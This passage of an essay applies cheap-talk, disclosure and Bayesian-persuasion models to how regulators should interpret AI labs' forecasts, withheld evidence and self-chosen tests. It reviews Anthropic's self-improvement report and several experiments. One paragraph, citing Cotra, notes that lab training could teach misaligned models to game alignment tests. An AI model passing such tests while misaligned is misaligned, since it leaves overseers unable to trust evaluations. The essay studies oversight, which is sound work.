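One remedy is to raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied repeated cheap talk in which the speaker doesn't know how far the listener's interests conflict with its own. If the possible conflict is large, the stakes start low and grow. Labs are in a similar position with a regulator who might use their candour against them. Starting with penalty-free reports of minor incidents could make more serious reports easier later, though labs would still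 be tempted to cheat on the most serious one.

### What people do in experiments

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Sobel and Crawford's theory with 92 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to one member of a pair, the speaker. The speaker sent a message about it to the other member, the listener, who then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The listener earned most by matching the secret number, while the speaker earned most if the choice was higher than the secret number by a fixed gap that both knew. No two people were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

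| Gap between their interests | Correlation of truth and message: theory / actual | Correlation of message and choice: theory / actual | Listener's average points: theory / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

As the theory's main prediction suggested, messages became less informative as the gap grew, and listeners relied on them less. But people communicated more than the theory predicted, especially at a gap of 4, where a rational speaker's message would have carried no information. This overcommunication did not fade over 31 rounds, and it also appeared when speakers saw only a noisy signal of the secret number.

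Listeners did not benefit from this extra honesty. At a gap of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, but a listener who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have expected 71.6. The messages did contain information, though. When the message was "5", the secret number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44 per cent of cases, so a listener who corrected for the exaggeration would have chosen about 3. Listeners as a group corrected too little. According to Blume and colleagues, by far the most common message was "9", the highest available, which matches the crowding at the top the theory describes.

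People were similarly credulous in an earlier market experiment that Blume and colleagues review. Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz let sellers who knew the quality of an asset describe it freely to buyers who did not. Buyers often believed over-optimistic descriptions and bid more than the assets were worth, although in theory the talk should have had no effect.

In *Cheap Talk Games* (2016), Hsieh and Wang ran a similar five-number game with 118 students in Taiwan. When the two sides' interests were the same, speakers sent an untrue message in only 8 of 245 rounds. When interests differed, messages again revealed more than the theory predicts. The students then played a simpler version with three numbers, and their behaviour moved closer to the theory. More speakers expected listeners to discount their messages and exaggerated further to compensate.

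In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) found little sign that speakers are honest by nature, so these results offer little reassurance that AI executives will be. They paired players into teams that exchanged opinions on how to play, which showed what each player expected of the other side. Most speakers who told the truth did so because they expected it to benefit them, based on often mistaken beliefs about listeners. The same people also reported private information to the experimenter with no opponent involved, and their honesty there did not predict their honesty in the game well.

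A lab's communications staff will have thought much harder about their audience than a student playing for 10 to 30 dollars, so a regulator shouldn't count on the lab to show the students' extra honesty. But she should worry about the listeners' mistake, because officials who hear a confident forecast are likely to correct it too little even when they know about the bias.

### How well the model fits AI labs

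Real regulators do not know b, and in the model a wrong estimate can lead to large errors. Suppose the regulator believes a lab's bias is 0.05 and interprets its messages accordingly, when the bias is really 0.2. The lab then says "imminent" whenever its true number is above about 0.32, and never says "far off". On the twenty-year scale, a lab that privately expects a capability in 13 years could lead the regulator to expect it in about five. Making labs reveal their financial interests would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. In experiments on expert advice, Chung and Harbaugh found that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but does not guarantee unbiased advice.

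The model also assumes that the two sides are talking about the same scale, but they may not be, because terms such as "recursive self-improvement" are used loosely. Agreed definitions would help only in part. Blume and colleagues point out that even a plain word such as "high" covers a different range depending on the speaker's bias, so two labs that say "soon" may mean different things.

Unlike the listener in the model, a regulator can commit to a response in advance, because governments can write it into law. Suppose the law required her to act on the lab's number as stated, up to a ceiling of 1 − b. With a bias b of 0.05, the lab would overstate by only 0.05, because that would already get it the response it wants. Her average squared error would fall by 97 per cent, compared with 81 per cent under cheap talk. With a bias of 0.2, it would fall by 65 per cent instead of 27. She would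 have to follow the rule even though she knew nearly every number was inflated, and she would still need a fair idea of b to set the ceiling.

Reputation is probably the worst fit, because it works only if somebody later compares the forecast with what happened. Regulators can do that for modest forecasts with clear dates. But if superintelligence arrives, it may change the world so much that no regulator could penalise a lab for misjudging the date. Even when a forecast can be checked, the result may come too late. Jack Clark's forecast runs to the end of 2028, and governments will have to decide on waiting periods between models well before then.

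## What does it mean when a lab has evidence but will not show it?

A lab that publishes a forecast without its reasoning may still have evidence for it, such as unpublished tests of its internal models. Economists use the term verifiable disclosure for cases where someone can choose whether to show evidence but cannot fake it. In such cases, if a lab wants a regulator to believe its forecast but won't show its evidence, the regulator has reason to suspect that the evidence is weak.

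### Why silence should mean the worst

Suppose five labs each have evidence that some capability is near, with strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator knows these values but not which lab has which. Each lab wants the regulator's estimate of its evidence to be as high as possible, and showing evidence has no other downside. If all five stay silent, the regulator can only assign each lab the average, 0.5, so the lab with 0.9 does better by showing its evidence. The average of the other four is 0.4, so the lab with 0.7 shows its evidence too. The average then falls to 0.3, and the lab with 0.5 does the same. That leaves an average of 0.2, so the lab with 0.3 also shows its evidence. Only the lab with 0.1 stays silent, and the regulator can infer its value. This process is called unraveling.

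*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may legally be vague but may not lie. If the label says "at least six apples", a sensible buyer expects exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If there is no label, she expects an empty box. Similarly, if a lab says that an internal model completes "at least a third" of a set of research tasks, a regulator should assume that it completes about a third.

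Unlike the argument about reputation in the last section, this one does not depend on any history between the two sides. Grossman chose a single seller whom the buyers have never met and will never meet again, because such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game, such as a regulated firm selecting data for a regulator. The listener's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable to it. The firm's best response is to show everything. But Milgrom's listener can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no regulator can currently do with an AI lab.

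The worst case is the result that would most hurt the lab's purposes, so it depends on what the lab wants. A lab that wants to seem close to a breakthrough would gladly show proof of fast progress, so its silence suggests that progress is slow. A lab that wants permission to release a model would gladly show that the model is bad at hacking, so its silence suggests that the model is good at it. The regulator therefore has to decide which result the lab would have wanted to show before she can interpret its silence.

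Unraveling also works only for things that somebody can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check. "Superintelligence within two years" is the same kind of claim. A lab can show how often its model has completed a training run without help, but it has no document that proves the date. At most, a regulator will see the measurements behind a forecast, and she will still have to judge what they imply about timing.

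### When showing has a price

In practice, many firms with good news keep it to themselves. Robert Verrecchia suggested in 1983 that one reason may be that showing evidence hurts the firm. Suppose the strength of a lab's evidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and showing it hurts the lab as much as a fall of c, say 0.1, in the regulator's estimate of that strength.

Take a lab of strength t that is exactly undecided. If it shows its evidence, it gets t − c. If it stays silent, she lumps it with all the weaker labs, whose average is t/2. The two are equal when

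t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If showing evidence has a cost of c, every lab with evidence weaker than 2c stays silent. At a cost of 0.1, labs below 0.2 stay silent, and the regulator should estimate a silent lab's evidence at 0.1. At a cost of 0.25, half of all labs stay silent, and her estimate should be 0.25. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no lab shows its evidence, so she learns nothing from a lab's silence.

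Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes Verrecchia's later finding that the cut-off for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious when a lab withholds its score on a well-defined test than when it withholds its researchers' general impressions.

For labs, the cost of disclosure usually comes from what competitors could learn. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows, and a training method clearly qualifies. Evidence can also be hard to share because the listener lacks the background to understand it. Grossman points out that explaining a doctor's research on ulcers to a patient might take four years of medical training. A regulator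 with technically skilled staff is easier to convince, so labs have one less excuse for withholding evidence and their silence is more informative.

Disclosure can also become less harmful to a lab over time. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu suggests that this might explain why firms report some accounting figures late, since the cut-off for disclosure drops as the information loses its value to competitors. A lab with good reason to hide a training result may have little reason to do so a year later, once its rivals have found the same technique.

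### When there may be nothing to show

Firms sometimes withhold information for reasons other than protecting secrets. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has the information. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed this idea in 1988.

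Suppose showing is free again, but a lab has evidence only with probability p. A silent lab may have none, in which case the regulator's best guess is still the overall average of 0.5. Or it may be hiding something weak. Labs with evidence show it if it is stronger than her estimate for a silent lab, so the cut-off t is also the value she should assign to silence. It solves

p t² + 2(1 − p) t = 1 − p

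If half of all labs have evidence, t is about 0.41. Silence hardly hurts a lab in this case, since only 29 per cent of silent labs are hiding evidence. If 90 per cent have evidence, t falls to about 0.24, and 68 per cent of silent labs are hiding evidence. If 99 per cent have evidence, t is 0.09, which is close to full unraveling.

Labs don't always look for evidence. Before the July incident, for example, OpenAI had left its tool for monitoring models' reasoning switched off. A regulator could change this by requiring labs to run a particular test and confirm that they have run it, even if she lets them keep the result private. That would raise p from perhaps 0.5 to nearly 1, making a lab's silence much more suspicious. Forcing labs to publish every result could instead lower p, because a lab that fears the answer might avoid running the test.

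### When the strongest evidence is the hardest to show

In the models discussed so far, no lab with strong evidence withholds it, but real AI labs might. The best proof that AI will soon design its own successors might be a training method that already does part of the job, and showing it would reveal the method to the lab's rivals. The best proof that a model can break into well-defended systems is a working attack, which could be dangerous to publish. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their discoveries about cryptography in December, they withheld the methods, which would have convinced outsiders.

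Showing the evidence then costs the lab more when the evidence is stronger. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, analyse a related case, in which a bigger gap between what managers and outsiders know makes disclosure more costly. Earlier models had treated the gap and the cost separately.

Suppose most labs lose 0.1 by showing their evidence, but the strongest fifth, those above 0.8, can't show theirs without revealing their methods. The silent labs now include some of the best, so silence looks better and more of the weaker labs stay silent too. Every lab below about 0.54 and every lab above 0.8 stays silent, so the regulator should interpret silence as 0.44, rather than the 0.10 that would be right if every lab lost 0.1 by showing its evidence.

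| Situation | Regulator's estimate after silence | Chance that the true strength is in the top fifth (20% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing costs every lab 0.1 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Showing is free, and 90% of labs have evidence | 0.24 | 6% |
| Showing is free, and 50% of labs have evidence | 0.41 | 14% |
| Showing costs 0.1, but the strongest fifth never show | 0.44 | 27% |

In the last row, a lab's silence makes the strongest case slightly more likely but lowers the regulator's average estimate from 0.50 to 0.44, so she can't treat secrecy as proof that the lab has something extraordinary. She should mostly keep her original estimate and ask more questions.

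### What a regulator should ask

The most useful question is whether the lab would show its evidence in confidence. Trade secrets and dangerous methods are reasons not to publish, but much weaker reasons not to show one official in private. If every lab, including the strongest, loses only 0.1 by showing its evidence in confidence, the case in the last row of the table becomes the case in the first, and the regulator should lower her estimate to 0.10 if a lab refuses. In the cryptography case, the labs had told the US government before they told the public, so their public silence about the methods is no reason to doubt them.

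How much a refusal means also depends on the regulator. If labs expect her to leak the evidence or use it against them, a lab might lose 0.25 by showing it to her confidentially, and a refusal would then mean only 0.25. Anthropic, for example, is fighting the US government in court over its designation as a security risk, so it has reason to be careful about what it shows that government, whatever the evidence is. The regulator can test whether distrust of her explains a refusal by letting the lab choose another qualified listener, such as an outside evaluator. If the lab turns down every listener, it has no good explanation left for withholding the evidence.

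A regulator should also ask whether the evidence exists. A dated list of the tests a lab has run, without the results, would let her distinguish a lab that is hiding a result from one that never ran the test. It would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

A regulator can also ask whether the lab could show its result without revealing its method. Suppose a lab reports that its agents finished a week's work in a day. It might reasonably refuse to describe how it trained them and still let an assessor set them a fresh task and watch. OpenAI let a journalist watch Astra at work before its release, so the company would struggle to argue that a regulator's visit was too dangerous.

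A regulator can also look at what the lab has published before. If it has published flattering results of the same type and invokes secrecy only for the others, secrecy is probably not the real reason for withholding them. If the lab says the evidence is too sensitive to release today, the regulator can ask on what date it will stop being sensitive. A lab that expects its forecast to hold up has little reason to refuse to give one.

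### Warnings that spur rivals

Labs that fear spurring rivals have a reason to understate their progress, and they may also keep quiet about danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders patch their systems, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

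In Ding's model, a lab has found verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning would include proof of the danger but no statement of how advanced the lab is. A lab counts as advanced if it has reached a technical milestone while its rival still has a chance of catching up. The rival sees whether the lab has published a warning, then decides whether to speed up its research. Speeding up is more profitable if the first lab is advanced, because there is a lead to contest, but riskier if the danger is confirmed.

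The outcome depends on the probability q that a lab with such a finding is advanced, and on what each side stands to gain or lose. The rival finds it worthwhile to speed up only if it thinks the chance that the lab is advanced is at least u. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses more than one that is not advanced. The warning is worth b to the lab, through better defences and any outside reward, and preparing it uses resources worth anything from 0 to C, with every value equally likely.

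Take q = 0.6, u = 0.4, b = 2.3 and C = 8, with a loss of 3 for an advanced lab and 1 for any other. Suppose the rival never reacted to warnings. Both types of lab would then warn equally often, 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would want to speed up after all. Suppose instead that it always reacted. An advanced lab would lose 3 to gain 2.3 and would never warn, so a warning would mean that the lab was not advanced, and speeding up would be pointless. The only stable outcome lies in between. Ding's formula for the rival's probability of speeding up is x = b/b†, where

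b† = 3 + (1 − q) × u × (3 − 1) / (q − u) = 3 + 1.6 = 4.6

So the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced lab expects to lose 1.5 by warning, and warns if preparing the warning costs less than 0.8, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Any other lab expects to lose 0.5, and warns if the cost is below 1.8, which happens 22.5 per cent of the time.

So of every 100 labs with a dangerous finding, 60 are advanced. Six of those warn, as do 9 of the other 40. Advanced labs therefore issue 40 per cent of the warnings, exactly the share at which the rival is indifferent, but they make up 64 per cent of the silent labs (54 of 85). A regulator who judged the industry's progress from its public warnings would underestimate that progress.

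Ding finds that rewarding labs for warning, the obvious remedy, also makes each warning more likely to provoke a rival. The table shows the effects of raising the return to warning by half, and of instead letting labs report to defenders through a channel the rival can't see. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report is worth 2.0 to the lab rather than 2.3.

| | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Advanced labs that report | Other labs that report | Public warnings that come from advanced labs |
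|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings only | 50% | 10% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Return to warning raised to 3.45 | 75% | 15% | 33.75% | 40% |
| Confidential channel added | 10% | 25% | 27.5% | 40% |

The higher reward produces 50 per cent more warnings, but it also more than doubles the number of times a rival speeds up. An official who counted the warnings and checked their quality would see only the improvement, because the share from advanced labs stays at 40 per cent. When labs can report confidentially, about half of the advanced labs that report do so privately. The rival then has much less reason to react, and both types of lab report more often.

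Ding also works out when warnings make an accident less likely, given that they prompt some people to patch systems and others to rush. A lab that would suffer in an accident and gets no outside reward will warn only if it expects the patching to do more good than the rush does harm, so its warnings reduce the risk. Outside rewards remove this assurance. In Ding's example, which uses different values, warning lowers the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points when the total return is 4, but raises it by 0.077 points when the return is 7. Publicity is also a reward, so the assurance is weaker for a warning issued while the lab is selling shares.

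These results depend on assumptions that a regulator can't yet check. Ding notes that we can't determine from public records whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The best evidence that labs react to such signals comes from OpenAI, which says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough. However, those rumours were about progress rather than danger.

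The model also has only one warning and one rival, which can either speed up or not. If the first lab's lead were too big to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced labs would have reason to speak up more. Real warnings often come with test scores, as Anthropic's did, so rivals don't have to guess how advanced the lab is. The figure is exactly 40 per cent in every row because all rivals share the same threshold. Ding finds that when rivals' costs differ, higher rewards raise the share of warnings from advanced labs, though by less than if rivals did not react.

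If an advanced lab loses more than a less advanced one when its rivals speed up, it will be more reluctant to warn publicly of danger, even when both have identical evidence. A capability forecast is a different kind of statement from a warning, but a lab that keeps quiet about danger to avoid alerting rivals would presumably keep quiet about its timetable as well.

### Listeners who trust silence too much

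All of these calculations assume a listener who thinks carefully about why a lab is silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this. In the experiment, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, senders should show every number above 1, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

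The senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unraveling was incomplete. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be generous about silence, and on average these expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

Receivers can keep judging silence too generously if they never learn what was hidden. Suppose they guess 2.5 whenever a sender hides a number. Senders with a 1 or a 2 both gain by hiding, so the hidden numbers average 1.5. If receivers learned this, they would lower their guess to 1.5, senders with a 2 would start showing it, and soon only senders with a 1 would stay silent. But this correction requires someone to tell receivers what the hidden numbers were, and an official whom a lab turns away usually never finds out what it was hiding.

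Real markets seem to stall in a similar way. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and obscure it with complexity. Sellers of more nutritious food tend to label it voluntarily, while sellers of less nutritious food often don't, and demand shifts when the law makes everyone label. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled food, compulsory labels would have changed demand much less.

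One experiment suggests that a regulator can gain a lot from seeing only part of the evidence. People decided whether to hand tasks to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When they could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, their choices improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Even with full information, participants gave only about 58 per cent of the predictions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. But the researchers chose what participants saw, and partial evidence would be less helpful if a lab chose which part to show.

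The receivers were too generous in interpreting silence when showing the number had no downside. A regulator who learns from them could be too harsh on a lab whose best evidence would reveal how it builds its models, inferring 0.10 from its silence when she should infer 0.44. She can get some of the feedback the receivers lacked by writing down what she thinks a lab is hiding each time it refuses to show her something. Many internal models are eventually released, and outsiders can then measure what they do, so over a few years she would learn whether she had been too trusting of each lab or too harsh.

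## What if the lab shows evidence but chose the tests itself?

A lab can publish accurate results and still steer a regulator by choosing which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a speaker can gain this way. In its model, the speaker chooses an investigation before anybody knows what it will find, then reports the result truthfully and in full. The main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and who decides which forensic tests to order and which questions to ask an expert witness.

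### Designing a test to persuade

Suppose a regulator will begin emergency preparations if she thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that some capability is imminent. She and the lab both initially put the chance at 30 per cent. The lab wants the preparations to begin whatever the truth is, perhaps because they would burden its rivals. She does nothing if the lab runs no test, and acts 30 per cent of the time if it runs a perfect one.

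A lenient test serves the lab better. The lab sets the pass mark low enough that the test is always positive when the capability is imminent, and is also positive 3 times in 7 when it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the capability is imminent in 300, and the test is positive in all of those and in 300 of the other 700. Half of the 600 positive results are right, so the regulator's estimate after each one is exactly 50 per cent, which is enough for her to act. She therefore acts in 60 per cent of cases, although the capability is imminent in only 30 per cent.

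She knows all of this, including the lab's motive, and her beliefs are correct on average. Her belief is 50 per cent after a positive result and zero after a negative one, which averages 30 per cent over all 1,000 cases. Bayes' rule requires only that average, so the lab can choose how her beliefs spread around it. The lab loses nothing by making her certain after a negative result, since she wasn't going to act anyway. If the test were any more lenient, a positive result would leave her below 50 per cent and she would ignore it.

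The test does not help the regulator. Her threshold of 50 per cent means that she considers needless preparations as bad as missed dangers, and she would make 300 mistakes in 1,000 cases with or without the test. The test only changes the mistakes from missed dangers to needless preparations.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the lab couldn't do better under any other rules of communication. It can get the regulator to act with a probability of at most her prior divided by her threshold, here 30/50, or 60 per cent. If her prior is 5 per cent, no lab can get her to act more than 10 per cent of the time, as long as she reasons carefully. A regulator who acts on labs' evidence much more often than that is either misreading it or started with too low a prior.

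The same method works for a lab that wants to be left alone. Suppose a regulator is 70 per cent sure that a new model is dangerous and will allow its release only if she thinks it at least as likely to be safe. A test that always clears a safe model and clears a dangerous one 3 times in 7 gets the model released 60 per cent of the time. But if she already thinks the model is probably safe, she will allow its release without a test, so testing can only hurt the lab's chances. When a lab has run no test, the regulator should therefore ask what she would have done without one.

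The model assumes that the lab doesn't know the answer when it designs the test. But a lab that has watched its internal AI system at work for months has a fair idea of the answer, so choosing a lenient test when a strict one was available is evidence against its claim.

### Promising to report whatever the test shows

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the lab committing to a test in advance and reporting whatever it shows. They list settings where this is realistic. US law obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. A lab testing an internal model, however, can usually look at the result first, then decide whether to publish it, repeat the test or move the pass mark.

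Doubts about commitment hurt the lab too. Suppose the regulator thinks the lab might announce a positive result regardless of what the test showed. If she puts that chance above 3 in 7, even a perfect test can't bring her to 50 per cent, and she will ignore every announcement. If she puts it at 1 in 5, the lab can still persuade her, but only with a stricter test that gives false positives 2 times in 7 rather than 3 in 7. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* starts from a similar case, in which a central bank usually publishes its official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers.

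Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested these ideas on 384 New York University undergraduates. In each round a computer drew a ball from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. The listener earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, while the speaker earned $2 whenever the listener guessed red. The speaker first announced a plan for which message to send for each colour, then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan. The original plan took effect with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, which both players knew. In some sessions speakers could lie, while in others they could only tell the truth or say nothing about the colour.

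The table shows how much the messages revealed, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a perfectly rational listener.

| Chance that the announced plan takes effect | Speaker can lie: theory / actual | Speaker can only withhold: theory / actual |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.57 / 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.77 |

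When speakers could lie, binding them to a plan made their messages more informative. But they readily broke their plans when they could revise them in secret. When speakers had an 80 per cent chance of being held to their plans, the announced plans scored 0.43 for informativeness and the secret revisions scored 0.02.

When speakers could withhold information but not lie, binding them had the opposite effect, as the theory predicts. A speaker who can make a binding promise can plan to say nothing about every red ball and about half of the blue ones, which makes silence persuasive. Without such a promise, unraveling makes silence a sign of a blue ball.

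In theory, if speakers are fully bound to a reporting plan, it should make no difference whether they can lie. In the experiment, the messages of fully bound speakers scored 0.77 for informativeness when they could not lie and 0.34 when they could. Fréchette and his co-authors attribute much of the gap to speakers who behaved as though their plans did not bind them. A lab's staff would probably use the power to commit better than students do. But checkable messages were more informative at every level of commitment, so a regulator who can have only one should prefer the ability to check a lab's results over the lab's promise to report them faithfully.

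### Choosing among results

A lab that hasn't committed in advance to which tests it will publish can run many and publish the best. Suppose a model that has some capability passes a test 80 per cent of the time, and a model that lacks it passes 10 per cent of the time by luck. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises a 30 per cent prior that the model has the capability to 77 per cent.

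Now suppose the lab runs ten independent tests of this kind and publishes one that the model passed. A model with the capability will almost certainly pass at least one. A model without it has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of doing so. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, so the result raises the probability that the model has the capability only from 30 to 40 per cent. The published result looks the same as if the lab had run a single test, but it justifies acting only if the lab did run a single test.

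The regulator would learn far more from all ten results than from any single one. If the model passed five tests, the likelihood ratio would be about 18, which would raise the probability that it has the capability from 30 to 88 per cent. If it passed only one, the odds would be about 220,000 to 1 against the capability, but a lab that reported only that pass could present it as good news. Tests of one model are rarely independent, so the real figures would be less extreme.

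Choosing how to analyse the data has the same effect as choosing among tests. METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 assessing how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR treated the benchmarks (standard tests). METR published the range, but an analyst who wanted to reassure or alarm people could have published only one end of it without altering any data.

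A lab can also weaken a test by training its models for it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether a lab's training simply taught its models to game alignment tests. If aligned models pass 80 per cent of the time, and training raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10 to 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 8 to 2.

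### Anthropic's evidence that AI is building AI

Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, is a good test case for these ideas because it contains previously unpublished internal data. Anthropic chose the measures, collected the data and wrote up the results. It also attached a caveat to each of the five main figures.

The first is Claude's share of the company's merged code, which was more than 80 per cent in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and software generates some of the remaining lines automatically. Outsiders cannot inspect the code or the records. An earlier dispute showed how much the definition matters. Amodei had said it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90 per cent of code within Anthropic, then told the interviewer that this held on many teams but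 not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the figure was not true of the company as a whole.

Critics mostly accept that Claude writes a great deal of code but question what follows from it. *Anthropic：AI 代码占比超 80%，执行力价格趋近零，人类价值转向判断力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argues that writing 80 per cent of the code is not the same as doing 80 per cent of the research, since people still choose the direction and judge the results. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says the code figures show a helpful technology rather than "a great leap".

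The second figure is the eightfold rise in code per engineer, measured per day from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out by how much. If researchers spend a share β of their time on coding, and their code output grows by a factor M while their other work stays the same, a standard economic model implies that their total output grows by

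U = M^β

For people who spend half their time coding, producing eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. Overall progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt under which 2.8 times the research output would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.8.

Claude may also write longer code than a person would for the same job. By a rough estimate, developers in an early-2025 METR trial wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 gives 4.4, which lowers the speed-up in overall progress to about 1.5 times. Engineers may also be producing code of little value that nobody would have written by hand. However, Kwa's calculation leaves out any speed-up from Claude outside coding, which could make the estimate too low. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times the research output, says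 that others at METR disagree, and notes that Anthropic's internal data could resolve at least part of the question.

The third figure comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. It warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that people shouldn't expect similar gains in real training. The comparison with people is also limited because the 4-fold estimate covers only a day's work, and a researcher with more time might do better.

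This is still the strongest of the five for a regulator. Repeating the same test on each release leaves less room to pick a flattering result, and anybody with the starting code, the checks and access to the models could run it again. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this sort of task, but little evidence about its ability to choose which tasks are worth doing. Huxiu's complaint about the report's data in general, that Anthropic set the exam and then sat it, applies here too.

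The fourth is a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 staff on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's trial, which Kwa also describes, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The trial used much older models and people with less practice, so it isn't evidence that AI slows Anthropic's staff, but it does show that self-reports can get even the direction of the effect wrong. An outsider could repeat the poll only with Anthropic's help, and would be asking the same people, many of whom own shares in the company.

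The fifth concerns judgement, the part of research that Anthropic says is still mostly human. Its team searched real working sessions for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and found 129. They showed models each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It favoured Claude Opus 4.5 in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

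Anthropic says this is not a fair comparison, because the team picked moments when the person had done badly. A footnote gives the result for 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of those. If every moment in research were one of these two kinds, Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall only if they did badly about 68 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, though 129 cases is a small sample. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because the sessions are private.

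A lab that cared only about persuading people would be unlikely to have printed the 20 per cent, even in a footnote. The caveats make the report more credible, but a regulator can't tell from them how many other measures Anthropic looked at. The five figures are also not independent evidence, because the first two count the same lines of code in different ways and the staff who answered the poll are presumably impressed by much the same work. Anthropic did not respond when Scientific American asked about the criticism that the company had overstated what its systems can do.

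### Who decides what goes in

In his September essay, Amodei admitted that Anthropic's risk reports and model cards (documents that describe each model's tests and risks) run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, comments that such accounts are incomplete even when nobody lies, because a company employee decides where they stop.

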